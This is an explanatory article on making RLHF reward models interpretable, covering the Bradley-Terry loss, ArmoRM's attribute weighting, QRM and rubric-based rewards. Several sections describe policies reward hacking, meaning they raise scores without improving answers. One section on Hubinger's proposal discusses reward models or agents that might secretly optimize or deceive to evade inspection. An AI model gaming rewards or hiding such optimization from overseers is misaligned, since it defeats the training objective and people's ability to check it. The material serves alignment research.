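# Interpretable and decomposed reward models for language-model training

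## What a reward model is, and the 2020 proposal to inspect it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

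The score is usually a single number without reasons. An answer may score well because it is correct, because it is long or because it flatters the user, and people can't tell which from the number alone. Researchers have tried several ways of making the score easier to interpret. ArmoRM splits it into nineteen named attributes and weights them according to the prompt, DeepSeek-GRM writes out a judgment before it gives a score, and other projects search trained reward models for the internal features that drive their scores. A demanding proposal from 2020, before any of these systems existed, called for people to examine the model's inner workings during training and correct what they find.

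### From a language model to a score

Engineers build a reward model out of a language model. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an internal state at each one, which is a long list of numbers. Its last layer turns that state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, engineers remove this layer and put a much smaller one, the reward head, in its place. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the head takes the internal state $h$ at the last token of the response and computes a weighted sum:

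$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned during training. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, $h$ has 4,096 entries. The head combines any information those entries contain about honesty, length or tone into a single number.

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected them for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, yielding between six and 36 pairs. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another roughly 73 percent of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of noise.

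A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the labels to the scores. It gives the probability that a person prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one response a 2 and the other a 1. The difference is 1, and the formula returns $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The model thus predicts that 73 of 100 labelers would pick the first response. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

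$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ from the line above. If the labeler did pick the response with the 2, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler picked the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores the opposite way with nearly three times the force.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning. OpenAI therefore had to shift its model's scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. The loss also has no term for the reason behind a preference. If labelers favor correct answers, and correct answers in the data tend to be longer, a network that scores length will fit many of the labels just as well as one that scores correctness.

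### What happens when a policy optimizes the score

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes similar answers more or less likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

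The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It grows when the policy puts high probability on text that the starting model would rarely have produced, and $\beta$ sets the price. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this penalty. The objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

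where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. Small errors in the score can become large changes in behavior.

In *RM-Bench*, for example, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a publicly available reward model three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, but it scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence, with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, which is 0.18 more than the correct answer. In the formula above with $\beta = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds of the long wrong answer against the short correct one by $e^{1.8}$, or about six. Liu and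 colleagues attribute the higher score to length, but the extra clause also changes the tone, and we can't tell from the score which of the two the model rewarded.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without improving its responses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a clear case from Atari games, in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted. Something similar happens with language. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. The drift penalty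 slows this process, and a larger penalty slows it more, but penalizing drift does not remove the error in the reward model's score.

Leike and colleagues distinguish this gaming of a faulty reward function from tampering, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that computes or delivers the reward. Reading the inside of a reward model can help only against gaming. They thought a better reward model could in principle solve gaming, but they called the uncertainty about whether this works in practice possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

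Benchmarks can reveal some faults without examining a reward model's internals. *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly measures whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, in domains such as factuality, mathematics and following precise instructions. RM-Bench measures sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style by pairing correct and incorrect responses in concise, detailed and heavily formatted versions. When the incorrect response had the more attractive style, even a leading reward model of 2024 scored below chance, choosing correctly only 46.6 percent of the time.

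All three benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, or audit distribution, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Malik and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest benchmark score does not reliably produce the best policy. For instance, results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models. A benchmark can also show that a reward model makes errors without showing why.

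### Narrow reward modeling with transparency tools

The proposal to inspect reward models builds on a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind. They wanted agents that act as their users intend. In their approach, a reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The two train at the same time so that the user can close loopholes as the agent finds them. This separation is attractive for safety because a person who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for. Leike and colleagues also assumed that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, and argued that, if so, a reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than a policy. They listed interpretability as one of five routes to trust in an agent, along with design choices, testing,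 formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They pointed to promising interpretability techniques but did not specify a procedure.

Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, when he wrote *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). One of the eleven is "Narrow reward modeling + transparency tools", where transparency tools are techniques for examining a network's internals.

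1. For one particular problem or domain, developers jointly train a reward model on human feedback and an agent that pursues the reward. The human judges what the agent does, and the judgments refine the reward model.
2. Developers also train the agent to halt when it meets a situation too unlike those in its training, so that it does not carry its habits into places where nobody has checked the reward.
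3. The human uses transparency tools to examine the reward model's internal behavior and gives feedback on that too.
4. The human examines the agent in the same way. If something is wrong, developers can throw the model away and start over, a second chance that Hubinger, following the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, calls a "mulligan".

The third step is distinctive because it makes feedback on the reward model's internals part of the training loop. Before Hubinger's proposal, Leike and colleagues had included feedback on an agent's internal reasoning as an option for users of a more elaborate, recursive version of their scheme.

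He evaluated each proposal partly on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that people would like a system that really did pursue the training objective. Inner alignment means that training produces such a system. It can fail because a network might acquire a different objective and behave well only while doing so serves that objective. Inspection was mainly meant to address inner alignment, by letting a human prevent deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behavior from developing in either network.

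Deception is hard to detect directly, because a deceptive network may hide the evidence. Hubinger therefore suggested verifying simpler conditions that would rule it out. For the reward model, the condition is that it performs no optimization of its own, meaning it does not internally search for the possibilities that best serve some objective. An ordinary scoring function does no such search, but a reward model that did could, in the worst case, adjust its scores to steer the policy toward behavior its developers never intended. For the agent, the condition is myopia, meaning it selects its output by a fixed standard and not by the later consequences.

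Hubinger acknowledged several weaknesses in the proposal. The human inspector gets no help from the model, unlike in several of his other proposals. Checking for myopia might restrict the method to tasks with short-sighted rewards, and a narrow system may be less useful than a general one. On outer alignment, he thought the interaction between the feedback, the reward model and the agent was too complex to predict.

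### Early inspections, and a standard method without them

Around this time, a few researchers tried to interpret learned reward functions in environments small enough to check their interpretations. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in a simple grid, where an agent earned one point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. They computed saliency maps, which mark the input pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Predicting the reward correctly requires two images, one showing where the goal was before the move and one showing whether the agent covers it afterwards. The maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image.

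Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, returning 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. They tested this with edited images. When they deleted the goal, the network returned nearly 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they added a second goal while the agent stood on the first, the network returned nearly 0. When they added many goals, it returned a large negative number. The network had learned the wrong rule even though it was trained on the true rewards, which are cleaner than human judgments.

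Saliency maps can reveal faults in a reward model, but they don't show which faults are harmful. In a new grid with two permanent goals, the faulty network returned about 0 at a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. These values were wrong but correctly ordered, and a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network had learned to rely on the score display. Removing the display made its output much noisier, yet a policy trained on that output still averaged 540 points, against 934 with the true reward. But Michaud and colleagues could easily imagine a grid in which the shortcut would be disastrous, such as one containing an object that deletes all the goals.

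Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, attacked this difficulty by exploiting the fact that many reward functions lead to the same behavior. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, one can replace the reward $r$ with

$$r' = r + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for any function $\Phi$ of the state, where $\gamma$ discounts future reward, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Jenner and Gleave searched for the $\Phi$ that made a reward function simplest to look at, for example by bringing most of its values close to zero. When they had disguised a simple reward by hand, the search recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from preference comparisons in the grids stayed noisy and hard to understand even after the treatment, which suggests that the noise was genuine error and no mere disguise. Reward models for language have a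 similar freedom, since adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison between responses unchanged.

These experiments used very small environments. The argument that rewards are simpler than policies is weaker outside them, because a reward model for language is itself a language model with one layer replaced, and OpenAI's had six billion parameters.

Training from human feedback meanwhile became standard without any such inspection. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, including GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the finished language models were heavily scrutinized inside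 and outside companies, but developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. Training also moved beyond the proposal's narrow scope, with InstructGPT's prompts already ranging from brainstorming to summarization. Joint training survived only in part. OpenAI could collect new comparisons on the latest policy, but most of its data came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

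### Sparse autoencoders

By the time researchers turned to the insides of reward models for language, they had a better tool than saliency maps. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train on internal states recorded from the model under study. It rewrites a state $h$ as a list $z$ of feature activations and then tries to rebuild the state from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

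ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list $z$ is usually much longer than $h$, but training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero for any given text. A common loss for this purpose is

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

which penalizes both a poor reconstruction and a large total activation. Some versions instead keep only the $k$ largest entries. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "the response apologizes". The label remains a guess until someone tests it, and whatever part of $h$ the reconstruction misses has no label at all.

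### Five questions for a readable reward model

Hubinger's proposal requires more than a legible score, and the early experiments show where a legible score can mislead. Together they provide five questions to ask about any attempt to build an interpretable reward model.

1. Can a person see what the model rewards? Nobody can give feedback on internal behavior that looks like 4,096 unlabeled numbers.
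2. Is the reading causally true? A faithful explanation names what actually produced the score. The saliency maps only suggested the shortcut in the grid, and it took edited pictures to confirm it. In a language model, researchers can also switch off the part that supposedly matters, which they call an ablation, and see whether the score moves as predicted. Written reasons need the same test. Leike and colleagues hoped in 2018 that natural language would make reward models easier to interpret, provided that training did not produce rationalizations.
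3. Can someone correct a fault? The proposal feeds the inspector's findings back into training, so a diagnosis alone falls short of it. A correction should also leave the model's other judgments intact.
4. Does the correction hold once a policy optimizes against the score? A repaired model may pass every test on the audit distribution and still fail on the answers that a policy finds later. Only training a policy on the repaired reward, and judging the result by some other standard, can settle the matter.
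5. Can inspection rule out hidden optimization? This is much harder to establish than a particular bias. To show that a reward model has a taste for length, a researcher needs to find one mechanism. To show that it conducts no search of its own, the researcher has to account for the whole computation, including whatever the tools fail to reconstruct.

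## ArmoRM: nineteen named attributes weighted by the prompt

Developers can make a reward model easier to interpret by training it to give several named scores, such as correctness, safety and verbosity, and combining them by a visible rule. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) for this purpose in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. In their example, 40 percent of a response's score comes from its helpfulness and 60 percent from its length. A developer who can see that split can recognize the bias toward long answers and change the split to remove it.

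### Where attribute ratings come from

Training a model to score a named quality requires data in which someone has rated that quality. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a dataset for the chip company Nvidia. A 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and about 200 people in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each response had one rater, who did not compare it with the others.

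For the successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters, with at least three rating each response. It measured their agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 after Nvidia and its contractor clarified the guidelines, dropped unreliable raters and discarded about half of all the ratings. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.17 to only 0.43, so raters still often disagreed about how coherent a response was.

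*UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 to give each answer an overall score and to rate it for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw four answers side by side when rating these qualities, but only one at a time when giving the overall score. Nvidia's researchers distrusted ratings of this kind because nobody had established GPT-4's biases as a rater and people often did not check its work. ArmoRM was trained on both UltraFeedback and Nvidia's dataset.

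Many developers convert such ratings into preference pairs before training, which loses information. A pair of answers rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2, and the label doesn't show which quality made the difference. In *UltraFeedback*'s experiments, keeping the detail improved accuracy slightly. Adding other open datasets to the training mix improved a reward model by 3.1 percent when UltraFeedback contributed its overall scores and by 4.2 percent when it contributed its scores for specific qualities. Ratings also share a common scale across prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

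But a five-point rating scale is too coarse to record some preferences that direct comparisons reveal. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

### How ArmoRM computes a score

ArmoRM starts from an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that other researchers had already trained as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze this backbone, meaning that they never changed its parameters again, and replaced its reward head. The new head computes nineteen weighted sums of the internal state $h(x,y)$ at the last token of the response, one for each attribute:

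$$r_i = w_i \cdot h(x, y), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 19$$

They rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1, then chose the weights $w_i$ to minimize the squared difference between each $r_i$ and the corresponding rating. With the backbone frozen, this is ordinary linear regression, and they ran it on a CPU. The ratings come from eight datasets: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback, BeaverTails (safety), CodeUltraFeedback (programming), Prometheus and three collections from the company Argilla.

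| Dataset | Rated examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | is safe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
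| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | rating by a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

No example has all nineteen ratings, so the regression skips the missing ones. Wang, Xiong and colleagues included helpfulness twice because Nvidia's human raters and GPT-4 rated it under different guidelines.

Most of the attribute scores turned out to rise with verbosity. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of them:

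$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbosity}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ such that } \mathrm{Corr}(r_i', r_{\text{verbosity}}) = 0$$

With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the solution is the covariance of $r_i$ and $r_{\text{verbosity}}$ divided by the variance of $r_{\text{verbosity}}$, which is the slope of a line fitted to the two scores. ArmoRM uses Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, and computes it over the responses in UltraFeedback.

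A gating network then decides how much each attribute counts. It takes the backbone's internal state at the last token of the prompt, passes it through three layers of 1,024 units and returns nineteen weights $g_i(x)$, none of them negative, that sum to one. The final score is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x) \, r_i'$$

This arrangement, in which a gate weights several specialized parts, is a mixture of experts. The gate's weights cannot be negative, so the gate could not have cancelled the verbosity bias by itself. The gate also does not take the response as input, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights.

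The gate has no ratings to learn from, since nobody has labeled how much safety should count for a given prompt. It learns from ten datasets of preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, with everything else frozen:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (R_c - R_r)\big)$$

The multiplier $\beta$ starts at 100 and changes during training. Without it, the model's confidence in any preference could not exceed about 73 percent, because the scores lie roughly between 0 and 1.

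Suppose a prompt receives a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, and $\lambda$ is 0.3 for both.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Score before subtraction | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Before the subtraction, A scores $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.77$ and beats B. The subtraction lowers each of A's attributes by $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ but each of B's by only 0.09, so B wins. On a more dangerous prompt, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.7, and B would then win by 0.84 to 0.59 even without the subtraction.

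The subtraction removes an average tendency, so A loses 0.27 whether its extra words are padding or detail that the question required. Nvidia's guidelines soften this problem a little, since HelpSteer2's raters judged verbosity relative to what the prompt asked for. The correlation is also zero only over UltraFeedback's responses, and a policy in training may write quite different ones. (A later experiment on length tested what a policy does after developers subtract a single bias.)

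### Benchmark results and the position in 2026

In June 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge. An Nvidia reward model trained on HelpSteer2, with more than forty times as many parameters, scored slightly higher at 89.3. ArmoRM's largest gains over the Bradley-Terry model were on difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while it scored slightly lower on easy chat.

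Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the attributes and the gate for this gain, but their comparison can't establish that. The new parts also learned from additional data, including 80,000 pairs built from step-by-step mathematics, and the team did not train a single-score head on the same data. At Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one version to predict all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another to predict only helpfulness. The helpfulness-only version scored slightly higher on RewardBench, 93.0 against 92.4. The other four attributes did not improve accuracy, but the team notes that they can still provide insight into a response, which on this evidence is the reason to keep them.

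High scores on RewardBench also became less informative as models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after policy training.

ArmoRM scores 66.5 on the harder RewardBench 2, below some other attribute-based models. When Malik and colleagues published the benchmark in June 2025, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a descendant of ArmoRM with 27 billion parameters, scored 76.7, and URM, an attribute-based model of ArmoRM's size, scored 73.9. The leader, Skywork-Reward-V2, reached 84.1. It is also ArmoRM's size but gives only a single score. These models learned from different data, so the gap does not show how much accuracy is lost by using attributes, but a developer who wanted the most accurate reward model did not need attributes.

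ArmoRM remains useful in research in 2026. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) uses its separate objectives to test whether a policy trained for one mixture of preferences still performs well under mixtures it was not trained for. Other researchers who want explicit standards now use written criteria, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares judges that use such criteria on RewardBench 2.

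### Do the attribute scores match their names?

In an arithmetical sense, the attributes explain ArmoRM's score completely. Putting the formulas together gives

$$R(x,y) = \Big( \sum_i g_i(x) \, (w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verbosity}}) \Big) \cdot h(x,y)$$

For any one prompt, ArmoRM's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the backbone's internal state $h$, as in an ordinary reward model, and its nineteen attribute terms add up exactly to that score. In the example above, helpfulness contributes 0.477 of A's 0.50. This exact breakdown does not guarantee that the "helpfulness" term measures helpfulness, because the numbers in $h$ still come from an eight-billion-parameter network that nobody has explained.

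Wang, Xiong and colleagues hoped that people would use the attributes to verify that a reward model judges as humans do, but they measured only accuracy on RewardBench. They did not study whether people understand the scores or can predict the model's choices from them. They also did not check individual attributes, for example by comparing the honesty score with new human ratings of honesty. Causal tests on ArmoRM's internals came only in later work.

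The design gives some reason to doubt that the weights explain a score. Three of the nineteen attributes are ratings of overall quality: UltraFeedback's overall score, Argilla's overall quality and HelpSteer's helpfulness, which Nvidia's guidelines describe as "overall quality rating". Two more, the Prometheus score and the judge model's rating, have names that don't identify any quality. If most of the weight falls on these five, a developer learns little except that the model rated the response highly.

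ArmoRM also learns each attribute from a narrow set of examples, yet it scores every response on all nineteen. For example, it gives a poem a score for code readability, and nobody knows what that score means. The gate can still use the score, because the Bradley-Terry loss favors any weighting that predicts preferences, even one that no person would consider relevant to the prompt.

### Correlated attributes and halo effects

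Giving attributes separate names is informative only if their scores can vary independently. Nvidia's figures show that some of the ratings hardly vary independently at all. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets, and the agreement between raters in the final version of HelpSteer2.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 |
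|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In the HelpSteer data, correctness alone accounts for 72.7 percent of the variance in helpfulness, which is the square of their correlation ($0.8525^2$). Coherence, complexity and verbosity together add about a third of a percentage point. *HelpSteer* reports a total of 73.0 percent for the four attributes and presents this as a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89 percent.

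This makes the gate's weights hard to interpret. Suppose a response's helpfulness and correctness scores differ by 0.02. Switching their weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 then changes the total by only 0.016. Very different weights therefore fit the preference data about equally well, so a 90 percent weight on correctness may be an accident of training.

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness (0.94) may partly reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a response influences the ratings of its specific qualities. Nvidia's procedure could allow this because the same person rated every attribute of a response. The correlation was also higher than the raters' agreement with one another about helpfulness (0.79), as one would expect if each rater's general impression affected both ratings. This is weak evidence, because the two statistics are not strictly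 comparable. A direct test would have different people rate different attributes of the same response.

Nvidia's researchers explain the correlation between correctness and helpfulness without a halo effect. Nearly all of HelpSteer2's responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so helpful and unhelpful answers differed mainly in factual accuracy. The guidelines also taught raters to score the attributes separately. For example, a reply that blames eczema on a tainted soul gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence. A halo effect across all attributes should also have tied verbosity and complexity to helpfulness, but both correlate with it only very weakly.

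An experiment in *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) offers another reply. Quan divided 200 pairs of texts into two groups. For one group, three annotators simply chose the better text. For the other, they first judged five qualities, such as readability and logic, and then chose. They agreed more on each quality than annotators did when choosing directly, and judging the qualities first also raised their agreement on the final choice. If raters had only a general impression, specific questions should not have helped. The experiment supports asking about attributes, though it does not show that the answers are independent of one another.

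Quan's own reward model also uses attributes without remaining readable. It has a specialist network for each quality, but the last stage combines the specialists' internal states rather than their named scores. This raised accuracy on roleplay prompts from 56 to 68 percent. Quan expected the decomposition to help interpretability too, but users cannot add up the parts as they can with ArmoRM.

### Training a policy on weighted attributes

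Visible weights let a developer choose what to reward, but the policy may still not acquire the chosen quality. Nvidia's researchers trained a policy with PPO on a fixed sum of HelpSteer2 attributes:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

*HelpSteer2* chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench. The policy's score on a test of general helpfulness rose slightly, from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give true answers to misleading questions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. Nobody could have predicted this fall from the formula, which gave correctness the largest weight. *HelpSteer2* suggests that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

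### QRM: a distribution for each attribute

If half of readers find an answer excellent and half find it offensive, a regression model that predicts a single score per attribute will give it an average score, which hides the disagreement. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) therefore estimates a distribution for each attribute, while keeping ArmoRM's nineteen attributes and the same frozen backbone. Its quantile reward model (QRM) predicts nineteen percentiles of the rating for each attribute, from the 5th to the 95th in steps of five.

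Each prediction comes from a linear regression with a lopsided penalty. For the 5th percentile, a prediction that is too high costs nineteen times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles where only about 5 percent of ratings fall below it. A gating network then averages the attributes, percentile by percentile:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau) = \sum_m g_m(x) \, Q_m(\tau)$$

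QRM scored 91.2 on the four main categories of RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM. (ArmoRM's 89.0 includes a fifth category, which Dorka left out as flawed.)

Most of the training examples have one rating per attribute, so the spread of a predicted distribution reflects how ratings vary among responses that the backbone represents similarly, not how much people disagree about one response. Dorka names training on raw, conflicting ratings as future work. The averaging step can also erase conflict between attributes. If two equally weighted attributes are predicted at 0.2 and 0.8 with no spread, the formula gives 0.5 with no spread, whereas a mixture of the two distributions would have peaks at 0.2 and 0.8.

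Dorka used the distribution to train a cautious policy. Its reward was the expected value of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which punishes low scores more than it rewards high ones, with $\lambda$ setting the degree of caution. With $\lambda = 2$, a response that is certain to score 0.5 gets $-0.37$, while one that scores 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance gets $-0.49$, although both average 0.5. The cautious policy had higher estimated scores in the worst percentiles than a policy trained on the plain average, and a similar expected reward. But those estimates came from QRM, so the experiment does not show that people would find fewer bad answers.

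### Finding attributes without labels

A fixed list of attributes can miss what people want. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark of answers tailored to particular users, analyzes its data with a later version of QRM that predicts the five HelpSteer2 attributes. None of the five correlated much with which answer was better personalized.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to extract the attributes from ordinary preference pairs, which are much cheaper to collect than ratings. For each of 550,000 pairs they took the internal states of the chosen and the rejected response and computed the difference:

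$$z = h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)$$

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction $w_k$ is a reward head that scores a response as $w_k \cdot h(x,y)$. Luo and colleagues call the result a decomposed reward model. It has as many heads as $h$ has entries, though they mostly used the first hundred. To adapt the model to a new user, they weight each head by how well it predicts a few of that user's choices.

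Some heads did very well on particular qualities. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, head 9 picked the funnier response 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary single head. But head 9 was also the best head for user-friendliness, so neither label fits it exactly. Choosing the best of a hundred heads on a small test set will also produce some high scores by luck.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues drew a hundred random directions to use as heads and weighted them for each quality using five example choices. On the same Gemma model, this raised average accuracy from 71 percent for the single head to 85 percent, while the principal components reached 90 percent. Directions with no meaning therefore produced nearly three quarters of the principal components' improvement. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they produced about a third.

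The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* calls decomposed reward models "highly interpretable". Luo and colleagues are more cautious in their list of limitations. They did not examine each head to see which preference it captures, and they warn that some heads could capture harmful preferences because the method does not control what a head means.

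## Rubrics as Rewards: grading a response item by item

ArmoRM applies the same nineteen attributes to every prompt and gives each only a short name. A rubric instead states its criteria in sentences, usually written for one prompt, so anyone who reads it can see what the developers meant to reward. A language model, called the grader, checks the response against each item in the rubric, and a formula adds up its verdicts.

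### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose a rubric has $m$ items. Item $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is negative if the item describes a mistake, and the grader returns a verdict $s_i$ of 1 if the item holds for the response and 0 if it does not. The usual reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) defines it, amounts to

$$R = \max\left(0,\; \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_m s_m}{W_{+}}\right)$$

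where $W_{+}$ is the total of the positive weights, the most that a response could earn. Taking the maximum raises any negative result to zero.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe metabolic acidosis, or too much acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies four items adapted from that rubric to three invented responses.

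| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | yes | no | no |
| Explains why doctors give only part of the total at first | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends all 780 mEq without mentioning the risk | −1 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 2/12 = 0.17 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

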